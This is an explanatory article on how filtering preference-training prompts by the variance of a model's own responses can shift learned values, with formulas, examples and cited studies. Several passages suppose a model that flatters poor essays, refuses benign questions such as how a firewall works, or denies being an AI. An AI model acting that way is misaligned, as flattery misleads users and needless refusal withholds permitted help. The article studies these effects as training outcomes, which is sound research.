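# How filtering preference data by on-policy response variance biases learned values

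## How preference data are made and where prompts are dropped

Preference training is a late stage in building a language-model assistant such as ChatGPT, after the model has learned to write fluent text and follow instructions. Developers sample several answers to the same question, find out which ones a person or another model prefers, and adjust the model to make answers of that kind more likely. Comparisons cost money and take computing time, so developers often leave out questions on which the model's answers hardly differ, since comparing equally good or equally bad answers seems to teach the model nothing. A *variance filter* is a rule that keeps or drops a question according to how much the model's own answers to it differ. Researchers have mostly asked whether such filters make training cheaper and models more capable. But a filter also changes which questions a model learns from,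 and this may change its values, such as how readily it refuses requests, whether it says it is a machine, and which side it takes in an argument.

### From a prompt to a preference pair

The text that a user sends to a model is the *prompt*. The model responds by choosing one word or word fragment after another at random, according to probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can produce different responses on different runs. The model, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, is called a *policy*. An *on-policy response* is one that developers sample from the current version of the model they are training, rather than one written by a person or another model.

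Developers usually start with a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate worked examples of good answers. They then sample several responses from it to each prompt. For example, of four responses to "How to hack a computer?", two might explain how to break into a machine, one might refuse outright, and one might refuse but offer advice on protecting one's own computer. A *judge* then compares or scores the four. The judge may be a person, a language model with a written scoring guide, or a *reward model*, which is a language model that developers have retrained to output a single number for the quality of a response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the recipe that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022, in which developers build the reward model after fine-tuning on instructions and before reinforcement learning.

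The last step is to form a pair. Under the usual rule, which *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) sets out, the highest-ranked response becomes the *chosen* one and the lowest-ranked becomes the *rejected* one. Here the chosen response would probably be the refusal with advice, and the rejected one would be the more detailed of the two break-in guides. The other two responses go unused.

### The update

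Both reward models and the most common method of training on pairs rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that the judge prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for the prompt $x$. The function $r(x,y)$ gives each response a score, or reward, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt would not change any preference. Comparisons within one prompt therefore cannot distinguish a model that always answers it very well from one that always answers it very badly.

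To train a reward model, developers adjust $r$ until the judge's actual verdicts become as probable as possible under this formula. They can then train the policy to earn high rewards, with a penalty for straying from the model they started with. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The policy that best balances reward against straying has a known form: the starting model's probability for each response, multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

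$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where the rescaling factor $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. It therefore cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another, and the Bradley–Terry formula needs nothing except that difference. Substitution yields the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), the quantity that training tries to make small:

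$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \log\sigma\big(\beta\log q_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\log q_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs and $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of pairs, so the loss is an average over pairs. In each pair, $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser). The policy in training is $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. The ratio $q_\theta(x,y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is how many times as probable a response is under the policy in training as under the reference policy. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the reference policy.

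When training begins, the two policies are identical, both logarithms are zero, and every pair has the same loss, $\log 2$ or about 0.69. Each step then raises the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. A variance filter affects training only by changing which pairs are in $\mathcal{D}$. A prompt with no pair in the set contributes no term to the average.

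Group-based reinforcement learning doesn't use pairs. In the best-known method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the developer samples a group of responses to one prompt, scores each, and subtracts the group's average score to get each response's *advantage*. Suppose that two of eight responses to the hacking prompt refuse and score 1, while six comply and score 0. The average is 0.25, so each refusal has an advantage of +0.75 and each compliant response has one of −0.25, and the update makes refusals more likely and compliance less likely. (GRPO in its original form also divides by the group's standard deviation.) If all eight refuse, or all eight comply, every advantage is zero. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to make this kind of training more efficient, calls such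 a group "degenerate" because it uses its full share of computation but contributes nothing to the update.

### Where a filter drops prompts

Filtering prompts before labelling helps most when a developer pays people for the labels. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) sample five responses per prompt, use an inexpensive reward model to estimate how much preferences among them would vary, and train only on the prompts with the highest variation. They simulated the saving on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 60,000 prompts that already had labels. A model trained on the labels for the top tenth of prompts performed slightly better than one trained on all of them. The method saves only on labels, because the developer must still generate and score responses for every prompt to decide which to discard.

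When a language model is the judge, labels are cheap enough to collect for every prompt, so prompts are filtered after scoring. The most fully documented recent case is LLM-jp-4, a family of open Japanese models. In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) sampled four responses per prompt from their own fine-tuned model and used another model, gpt-oss-120b, to score most of them for helpfulness from 1 to 10. They kept a prompt only if its best response scored above 6 and beat its worst by at least 2 points. Safety prompts were scored from 1 to 5, and the best response had to score above 3 and beat the worst by at least 1 point.

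A prompt whose responses score 9, 9, 9 and 10 is dropped because the scores are too close. One with scores of 1, 2, 4 and 6 is also dropped, despite the wide spread, because no response was good enough to serve as an example. The rule therefore removes prompts that the developers' model consistently answers well and prompts that it answers badly, whether or not the bad answers vary in quality. Another rule excluded pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. For the smaller model, 154,561 pairs remained, of which 1,193 (less than 1%) came from the dedicated safety prompts. That small share may be due as much to the number of safety prompts available as to the filter.

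Other pipelines use different thresholds. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) discards a pair only when both responses have the same score, which is about the mildest rule possible. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), a study of small models, a prompt qualifies if its responses vary by more than a set threshold in either helpfulness or safety. It is harder to establish how much such rules remove. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) started with 60,850 prompts and four responses to each, and ended with 12,204 pairs for its smaller model and 14,679 for its larger one, roughly one pair for every four or five prompts. It also excluded some responses on other grounds, so low variance accounts for only part of that loss.

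Filtering after scoring saves only the compute that training on the dropped pairs would have used, because the responses have already been generated and judged. Quality is a second motive for filtering. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* reports that pairs without a meaningful difference between the two responses limit what DPO can learn. That reasoning is older than DPO. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) recounts that Bai and colleagues left ties, and every comparison where the annotator expressed only the weakest available preference, out of a 2022 Anthropic dataset of human preferences.

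In group-based reinforcement learning, the filter can run again at every training step, because the policy changes and a prompt whose responses once received different rewards may later receive identical ones. *Olmo 3* (2025), the training report of an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a filter that removes groups whose rewards are all identical and draws further prompts until the batch is full. Before training their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the developers also sampled eight responses to each prompt and removed prompts with a *pass rate* (the share of responses that succeed) above 62.5%. A prompt on which the model succeeded six times out of eight was therefore removed as too easy, even though its responses differed. The developers used the filter only in the reinforcement-learning stage. For the same reasoning models' preference pairs, they took chosen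 responses from one outside model and rejected responses from a much weaker one, so the variance of their own model's responses did not affect the selection.

Filters applied at each training step can discard most of what the model generates. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports that 60.7% of the groups went unused in one run that trained a model to use tools in mathematics. How much computation a filter saves depends on when it is applied. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, draws twelve times as many prompts as a step needs, generates sixteen responses to each, and checks the rewards before the computationally heavy pass through the training software. Dropped prompts skip that pass, but the procedure requires much more generation, which is often the slower part. In measurements gathered by Gholipour and colleagues, generation takes from about half to more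 than nine tenths of the time of a training step. Methods such as the one in *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) reduce generation too, by predicting each prompt's pass rate before generating anything and keeping the prompts in the middle of the range, but they may drop prompts because of wrong predictions.

### Learned values and bias

"Values" can suggest inner convictions. The term *learned values* here means something that an experimenter can count: the rates at which a trained model shows certain behaviours or stances over a stated set of prompts. One such rate is the share of requests for help with a crime that it refuses; another is the share of questions about its own nature that it answers truthfully. For a behaviour $k$ and a set of test prompts $Q$,

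$$v_k(\pi) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{x \in Q} \Pr_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,y \text{ shows } k\,\big],$$

which is the chance that a response sampled from the policy $\pi$ shows the behaviour, averaged over the prompts. The set matters. A model may refuse 95% of blunt requests for malware and 40% of the same requests inside a short story, and neither figure is *the* refusal rate.

*Bias* is then the difference in $v_k$ between two models, $v_k(\pi_{\text{filtered}}) - v_k(\pi_{\text{unfiltered}})$. Both start from the same checkpoint and are trained the same way, except that one is trained only on the prompts that pass the filter. Bias in this sense can be good or bad. If the filter raises the refusal rate for malware from 80% to 90%, the bias is +10 percentage points, and most people would welcome it.

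A filter that drops four prompts in five also leaves less to train on, and a model may differ simply because it has trained less. This definition therefore compares the filtered model with one trained on a random sample of equal size, to isolate the effect of which prompts were kept. Guo and colleagues ran comparisons with both random samples and a full dataset, but they measured general response quality on two standard tests. No published experiment appears to have filtered prompts by on-policy variance and then measured learned values as defined above. The case for or against a bias therefore has to come from theory and from experiments that each test one part of it.

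There is at least a general reason to expect some difference. Gholipour and colleagues point out that, in reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, dropping prompts changes the training distribution, so the updates optimize a different objective unless something corrects for the change. They add that good benchmark scores after filtering show that the new mixture works in the cases tested, not that training still optimizes the original objective.

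Guo and colleagues illustrate their measure with two prompts. A typical model always answers yes to "Are you an AI assistant?", with small changes of wording. When asked "How to hack a computer?", it sometimes refuses and sometimes helps. The identity question is a *settled prompt*, meaning that the judge rates the responses almost equally, and a variance filter drops it. The filter keeps the hacking question, a *contested prompt*, so training includes many updates about refusing and none about identity.

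Whether that matters depends on things the filter does not measure. All prompts train the same parameters, so updates from hacking prompts can change the answer to the identity question, and no pair in the training set would counter the change. The truthful answer may be robust enough to stay the same. But if the model had replied "No, I'm a person" every time, the filter would have dropped the prompt too. Some developers cover such questions separately. Liu and colleagues, for example, wrote a small set of questions and answers about their models for the fine-tuning stage and drew no preference pairs from it. Questions like the hacking prompt, by contrast, make up a larger share of the training than of the conversations the model is meant to serve, and the model may learn to refuse even a user who only wants to know how a firewall works.

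## What makes a prompt contested

Whether a prompt is contested depends on the policy and the judge as much as on the prompt. "How to hack a computer?" becomes settled once the model refuses it every time. It would also be settled for a judge that gave refusals and break-in guides the same score. This differs from the everyday sense, in which a contested question is one people disagree about. A model's responses can also differ in ways that matter neither to people nor to the judge. Five measures distinguish these kinds of variation.

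### Five measures of difference

*Variety of wording* is usually measured by entropy:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The entropy of a model's responses is zero if the model always produces the same text, and it grows as the model spreads its probability over more texts. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, use an example to show that entropy counts different wordings of the same answer as different responses. Asked for the capital of France, a model replies "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, for an entropy of 0.94. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy is still 0.94, although the model now gives the right answer nine times out of ten.

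*Variety of meaning* corrects for this. Kuhn and colleagues group the responses that mean the same thing, add up the probabilities in each group, and take the entropy over groups. The result is 0.94 for the first set of answers and 0.33 for the second. Two responses go in the same group if a small language model classifies each as implying the other, given the question. That test suits short factual answers better than long ones. A bare refusal does not imply a refusal with advice on security, so the two count as different meanings even if a judge scores them almost equally.

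For longer texts, researchers often compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. These comparisons need a careful baseline. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) reported in *Artificial Hivemind* that the same model gives very similar responses to open-ended prompts. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of this similarity comes simply from answering the same prompt, though some remains after they account for this.

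*Reward variance* brings in the judge. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it as the variance of the reward over responses sampled from the policy, and point out that it equals half the average squared gap between two independent samples:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_2 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)^2\Big]$$

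Doubling every reward quadruples the variance, so comparisons between reward models need a common scale. Razin and colleagues prove that the same reward model can produce high variance for one policy and low variance for another.

For a judge that scores each response 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, reward variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the pass rate. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, apply this to system prompts, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's message. They separate chance differences between responses under one system prompt from real differences in pass rate between system prompts. Chance accounted for most of the variance on competition mathematics, while the choice of system prompt mattered much more on a test of following instructions. A prompt whose responses always pass under one system prompt and always fail under another is therefore settled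 under each, but becomes contested when a developer pools the responses.

*Preference variance* (PVar), the measure that Guo and colleagues use for their filter, is the variance of the probability that one sampled response beats another:

$$\mathrm{PVar}(x) = \mathrm{Var}_{y_1, y_2 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)\Big]$$

In the formal definition of Guo and colleagues, the rewards are the ones implied by the policy itself. Those are all equal when training begins and change with every update, so in practice they use a fixed external reward model. With $n$ sampled responses that score $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the estimate is

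$$\widehat{\mathrm{PVar}}(x) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\Big(\sigma(r_i - r_j) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)^2.$$

The mean is exactly ½ because the sum includes every pair in both orders, and each pair's two probabilities add up to one. Five responses give 20 ordered pairs.

Reward variance, like the DPO loss, depends only on differences between rewards, as the formula from Razin and colleagues shows. Guo and colleagues cite this property of the loss as their reason for preferring PVar, but it does not distinguish the two measures. Unlike reward variance, PVar has a ceiling, so a wider reward gap adds almost nothing once the judge is nearly certain which response is better.

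*Disagreement among people* is the only one of the five that requires several people to judge the same responses. If a share $h$ of annotators (people paid to judge responses) prefers the first response of a pair, the variance of their verdicts is $h(1-h)$, which is largest at an even split. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler rule, which counts a pair as diverging if annotators pick different winners, unless nobody has more than a slight preference. By that rule, 39% of pairs are diverging in MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair, and 24% in HelpSteer2, which has three to five.

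### Good and bad responses

The simplest case has only two kinds of response. Suppose a response is good with probability $p$ and bad otherwise, and the judge scores good responses higher by a margin $m$. Draw two responses independently:

- With probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ they are of the same kind, and the preference probability is ½.
- With probability $p(1-p)$ the first is good and the second bad, and the preference probability is $\sigma(m)$.
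- With probability $p(1-p)$ the order is reversed, and the preference probability is $1-\sigma(m)$.

The mean is ½, so pairs of the same kind add nothing to the variance. Each mixed pair lies $\sigma(m)-\tfrac12$ away from the mean, in one direction or the other. Therefore

$$\mathrm{PVar} = 2p(1-p)\,\big(\sigma(m)-\tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2.$$

The factor $2p(1-p)$ is the probability that two responses differ in kind, and $(\sigma(m)-\tfrac12)^2$ measures how decisively the judge separates them. Reward variance in the same case is $p(1-p)\,m^2$, which grows without limit as the margin $m$ increases. If $p$ is 0.6 and the margin doubles from 3 to 6, reward variance quadruples, while PVar rises by only about a fifth.

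The table applies the formula to four prompts with invented but plausible numbers. The last column is the chance that five sampled responses are all the same kind.

| Prompt | $p$ | $m$ | $2p(1-p)$ | $(\sigma(m)-\tfrac12)^2$ | PVar | All five alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you an AI assistant?" (good: yes) | 0.99 | 3 | 0.020 | 0.205 | 0.004 | 95% |
| "How to hack a computer?" (good: refuses) | 0.60 | 3 | 0.480 | 0.205 | 0.098 | 9% |
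| Request for feedback on a poor essay (good: candid) | 0.02 | 3 | 0.039 | 0.205 | 0.008 | 90% |
| Request with two nearly equal ways to answer | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.0006 | 0.0003 | 6% |

The hacking prompt scores far above the rest. The last prompt's responses are split evenly between two kinds, but it scores lowest because the judge rates both kinds almost the same.

The model almost always answers the identity question correctly and almost always flatters when asked for feedback, yet the two prompts have variances of 0.004 and 0.008, and a filter that keeps prompts like the hacking request would normally drop both. The small difference between them doesn't reflect which behavior is right. Swapping $p$ and $1-p$ leaves the formula unchanged, so the identity question would still have a variance of 0.004 if the model denied being an AI 99% of the time. The average score would distinguish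 the two cases, and a developer who has computed the variance already has the numbers to compute it.

Developers can only estimate PVar, and with five responses the estimate is crude. If all five essay reviews flatter, the estimate is zero. About 9% of the time, one of the five is candid, which makes 8 of the 20 ordered pairs mixed and raises the estimate to 0.082, close to the true value for the hacking prompt. The estimate is right on average, but luck largely determines whether a rare good response gets into the training set. The hacking prompt also has a 9% chance of looking completely settled.

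The formula also has a maximum of 0.125, at $p = 0.5$ and a very large margin. An estimate from five responses can reach 0.15 if the responses are of only two kinds. Guo and colleagues observed values up to 0.25, which is possible only if the responses fall into several grades of quality with wide gaps between them. A filter that keeps only the very highest scores may therefore favour a creative-writing prompt with five clearly unequal responses over one that the model either refuses or complies with.

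### Three hard cases

People disagree deeply about whether abortion is wrong, but a model asked that question might always set out the main positions and decline to choose. Its responses then all mean the same thing and score the same, so the prompt is settled and a variance filter drops it. Annotators comparing two of these responses might not disagree either, because the two would be nearly identical. Preference data shows disagreement about a topic only if the responses differ on the points people disagree about.

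Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found this gap on everyday requests as well. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, whose preferences between responses with traditional and secular values varied widely. But when the researchers sampled four responses from a model, at least one leaned towards traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged over 21 models. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, did not reliably widen the range of values.

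The filter can also make the opposite mistake and keep a trivial question. The model might answer "What is the capital of France?" with one word, a full sentence, or a bulleted list with a short history of Paris. The answer is the same each time, so whether the prompt is contested depends entirely on how the judge scores style. If half the responses use a format that the judge scores 2 points higher, PVar is 0.073, about eighteen times the figure for the identity question, and the filter keeps a prompt that can teach the model only formatting. People also differ in their stylistic preferences. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined diverging pairs for causes, allowing more than one per pair, and found differences in length in 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. Disagreement over whether to comply or refuse appeared in only 5% and 4%.

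In the third case, the prompt leaves unclear what the user wanted. One HelpSteer2 prompt, which refers to the database program PostgreSQL, reads "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One response describes the server's virtues in the first person, while the other displays a command prompt and waits for input, and both are fair readings. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found this kind of underspecification in about a fifth of diverging pairs in each dataset. Because the responses differ in meaning, the prompt is contested if the judge favours one reading. Training then teaches the model to guess that reading. A model could instead ask what the user meant, but the language-model judge in their tests gave clarifying questions an average of 6.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for responses that covered several readings.

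Better instructions can remove this sort of variation. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had three people and 13 language models classify the same political texts. After the researchers rewrote one vague set of instructions, agreement among the people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the people. Clearer instructions would not settle a dispute over abortion, however. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity, differences in interpretation and differences in values as sources of disagreement, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some annotators' answers reflect no underlying preference.

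### Do judges detect disagreement among people?

If a judge reproduced people's verdicts exactly, a variance filter would drop the differences that divide people and keep the ones on which they agree. If annotators split evenly between a refusal and a compliant response, the preference probability would be ½, and the margin and PVar would both be zero. If 95% of them preferred the refusal, the margin would be about 2.9 and PVar would be high, provided the model produced both kinds of response.

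Real reward models do not work this way. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between two rewards is a sign that annotators disagree. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen pair on which annotators disagreed had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair on which they agreed. Guessing would give 0.5. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, so the gaps were, if anything, slightly larger where annotators disagreed. One of these models, which scored 0.49, was a larger model from the same family as the one Guo and colleagues used to compute PVar.

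Training methods explain part of this. Developers commonly keep only the majority choice among several annotators, which records a narrow majority as a clear preference. But training on every individual verdict did not help in these tests. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a related problem in which reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tend to pick up irrelevant cues such as text format.

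Language models did little better as judges. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested one that named a winner in 74% of the diverging MultiPref pairs, against 73% of the pairs with clear agreement. On HelpSteer2 it named a winner somewhat less often in diverging pairs, 57% against 65%. When annotators were divided between a response that complied and one that refused, it chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. With such a judge, a variance filter would keep many of these prompts, and training would push the model towards complying with requests that divide people.

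Reward models that predict a spread of scores as well as an average do better. The versions Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose scored 0.58 to 0.65 on the same test, which is still far from reliable detection. The one they tried on both datasets chose people's preferred response as often as an ordinary reward model did. Work on such models continues. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), for example, tests them on four datasets with annotator disagreement.

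There is only weak evidence that a model's own variability signals human disagreement in preference data, regardless of what the judge does. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked language models what share of annotators would give a particular verdict, and compared the variance this implied with the variance among real annotators. For the helpfulness of chatbot responses, the correlation averaged between 0.10 and 0.18 depending on the method, and the best single result was 0.23. In 95% of comparisons, sampling ten verdicts and counting them, which is closer to what a variance filter does, tracked human variance less well than asking for the share directly. In content moderation, *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) likewise finds that models' uncertainty does not fully match people's.

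Other results, however, provide substantial evidence that model answers do vary more on questions that divide people. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, the 13 models disagreed with one another much more on texts that divided the human coders. The study measured disagreement as $2p(1-p)$, the same factor as in the PVar formula, with $p$ now the share of models that answered yes. On the more reliable tasks, it rose from 0.075 where the coders were unanimous to 0.250 where they were split. Variation across repeated runs of a single model was also informative about human disagreement, more so for some models than others. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) found that chat models gave less consistent answers on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving.

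These studies mostly made the model choose from a short list of answers. In open conversation it can respond in other ways, including with the neutral summary that makes the abortion prompt settled. Overlap is therefore most likely where a question is ambiguous or forces a choice, and least likely where earlier training has given the model one standard reply to a divisive subject.

Some developers filter on human disagreement directly. The public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out examples on which annotators disagreed strongly, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues had to obtain the individual judgments to study them. A developer who applies a variance filter to that release removes more prompts for an unrelated reason, because the model's responses to them hardly varied.

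## Why settled prompts are thought to teach little

The case for a variance filter is a short argument about gradients. A *gradient* is a list of numbers, one per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. Training moves the parameters a small step against the gradient, so the gradient's length, or *norm*, largely determines how far they move. The argument runs as follows:

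1. If the judge sees little difference among a model's responses to a prompt, the prompt produces a small gradient.
2. A prompt with a small gradient teaches the model little.
3. Developers therefore lose nothing by dropping it.

Several theorems link low variance to small gradients, but only under conditions that ordinary preference training doesn't meet. The link between small gradients and little learning is even weaker.

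### Theorems that limit the gradient

The earliest of these theorems concerns reinforcement learning. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that if $V(x)$ is the expected reward on a prompt $x$, then

$$\|\nabla V(x)\| \le 6L\gamma \cdot \mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]^{1/3}.$$

Here $L$ is the maximum length of a response, and $\gamma$ measures how much the model's scores for possible next words can change when its parameters change. Reinforcement learning shifts probability from worse responses to better ones. When every likely response earns about the same reward, whether high or low, shifting probability among them barely changes the expected reward, so the gradient is close to zero.

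In 2025 Razin and colleagues derived a limit on training speed from this result. The time needed to raise the expected reward on any prompt by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the average variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time. They then trained a small language model with several reward models. Initial reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in training reward after one pass through the data. Training was slower with a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave very close scores than with less accurate models that spread their scores out. These runs are evidence that low variance slows training, but they don't show which prompts a developer should drop, because they all used the same prompts.

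Guo and colleagues carried the idea over to DPO. Their main theorem is

$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x)\| \le C \cdot \mathrm{PVar}_\theta(x)^{1/3}, \qquad C = 8\beta L\gamma,$$

where the subscript $\theta$ marks the formal version of preference variance, which uses the rewards implied by the policy itself. Write $p_\theta(y_w,y_l)$ for the probability that the policy's implied rewards give to $y_w$ beating $y_l$, and $s(y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the direction in which the parameters must move to make response $y$ more likely. The proof starts from

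$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y_w,y_l\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(1-p_\theta(y_w,y_l)\big)\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

and has four steps:

1. *Split the pairs.* Pick a threshold $c$. Call a pair decisive if $p_\theta$ is more than $c$ away from ½.
2. *Limit the contribution of the indecisive part.* If $p_\theta$ were exactly ½ for every pair, the average would be zero, because $y_w$ and $y_l$ come from the same distribution and their directions cancel. Guo and colleagues replace $p_\theta$ with ½ for the decisive pairs. Every value now lies within $c$ of ½, so this part of the gradient is at most $4\beta L\gamma \cdot c$.
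3. *Limit the contribution of the decisive pairs.* By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a quantity lies more than $c$ from its mean is at most its variance divided by $c^2$. The mean is ½, so decisive pairs have a probability of at most $\mathrm{PVar}_\theta/c^2$, and they add at most $4\beta L\gamma\cdot\mathrm{PVar}_\theta/c^2$.
4. *Choose the threshold.* The sum of the two limits is smallest at $c=(2\,\mathrm{PVar}_\theta)^{1/3}$. Substituting gives a constant of about 7.56, which Guo and colleagues round up to 8.

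### Adding the judge

The algebra is sound, but the starting formula leaves out the judge. Both responses are sampled from the model, and one is labelled the winner regardless of quality. This is equivalent to labelling pairs by coin toss. When DPO begins, the policy and the reference policy are identical, so $p_\theta$ is ½ for every pair, $\mathrm{PVar}_\theta$ is zero for every prompt, and the theorem implies that the gradient is exactly zero. Real training moves away from this starting point because a judge outside the policy has chosen the winners. Training on coin-toss labels would only pull a policy back towards the reference.

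A similar limit does hold once the judge is in the calculation. Draw $y_1$ and $y_2$ independently from the policy, and suppose that the judge prefers $y_1$ with probability $p_J(y_1,y_2)$. The expected gradient is then

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_J(x) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(p_J(y_1,y_2)-p_\theta(y_1,y_2)\big)\big(s(y_1)-s(y_2)\big)\Big].$$

At the start of training $p_\theta$ is ½. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product by the typical sizes of its two factors:

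$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_J(x)\| \le \beta\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(p_J-\tfrac12)^2\big]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|s(y_1)-s(y_2)\|^2}.$$

The expression under the first root is the preference variance computed from the judge's probabilities, $\mathrm{PVar}_J$. The one under the second simplifies because $s(y)$ averages to zero over the policy's own responses: probabilities always sum to one, so making some responses likelier makes others less likely. Since the two draws are independent, the expression equals $2\,\mathbb{E}\|s(y)\|^2$, and

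$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_J(x)\| \le \beta\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{PVar}_J(x)\;\mathbb{E}\|s(y)\|^2}.$$

Low preference variance under the judge therefore means a small expected gradient at the start, as long as the labels follow the judge's probabilities. But the limit on that gradient grows only with the square root of the variance. In the invented example above, the hacking prompt had about 24 times the preference variance of the question "Are you an AI assistant?", so its limit is only about five times as high, assuming that $\mathbb{E}\|s(y)\|^2$ is the same for both prompts. That quantity depends on the texts and the model, and no variance filter measures it.

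Guo and colleagues treat the outside judge differently. Their second theorem replaces $\mathrm{PVar}_\theta$ with a fixed reward model's estimate from before training and adds an error term with three parts: the disagreement between the policy's implied rewards and the reward model, the reward model's own error, and how far the policy has moved since the estimate.

The first part can be much larger than the variance. It is twice the largest disagreement over all possible responses, and at the start of training the implied rewards are all zero. If the reward model's scores for a prompt span just three points, centred on zero, this part is 3, while preference variance can never exceed 0.25. The limit for a prompt with the maximum variance is then less than 3% higher than for one with none. Guo and colleagues say their experimental results suggest the errors are small enough in practice, so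 their argument rests mostly on the experiments.

### Tiny differences and full-sized updates

Under the usual rule for making pairs, labels don't follow the judge's probabilities. The response with the highest score becomes the winner every time, even if it leads by a hundredth of a point. Guo and colleagues built their own pairs this way in the experiments that compare halves of a dataset. The label is then always 0 or 1, which is always ½ away from ½, and the variance drops out of the limit. The update from a single pair at the start of training is proportional to

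$$\tfrac{\beta}{2}\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big),$$

whatever the gap between the scores. Its size still depends on how much the two texts differ, and nearly identical texts partly cancel. But the judge's near-indifference does nothing to shrink it.

In the earlier example of a request with two nearly equal ways to answer, the judge's margin was 0.1 and the preference variance was 0.0003. A judge with that margin prefers the better kind of answer 52.5% of the time. If labels followed those odds, the average push towards the better kind would be proportional to 0.025. Under the winner-takes-all rule, it is proportional to 0.5, which is twenty times as strong. For the hacking prompt, which has a margin of 3, switching to the winner-takes-all rule strengthens the push by only about a tenth. The two prompts therefore push the model about equally hard under that rule, even though one concerns refusing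 to help a hacker and the other concerns a difference that barely affects the judge's preference.

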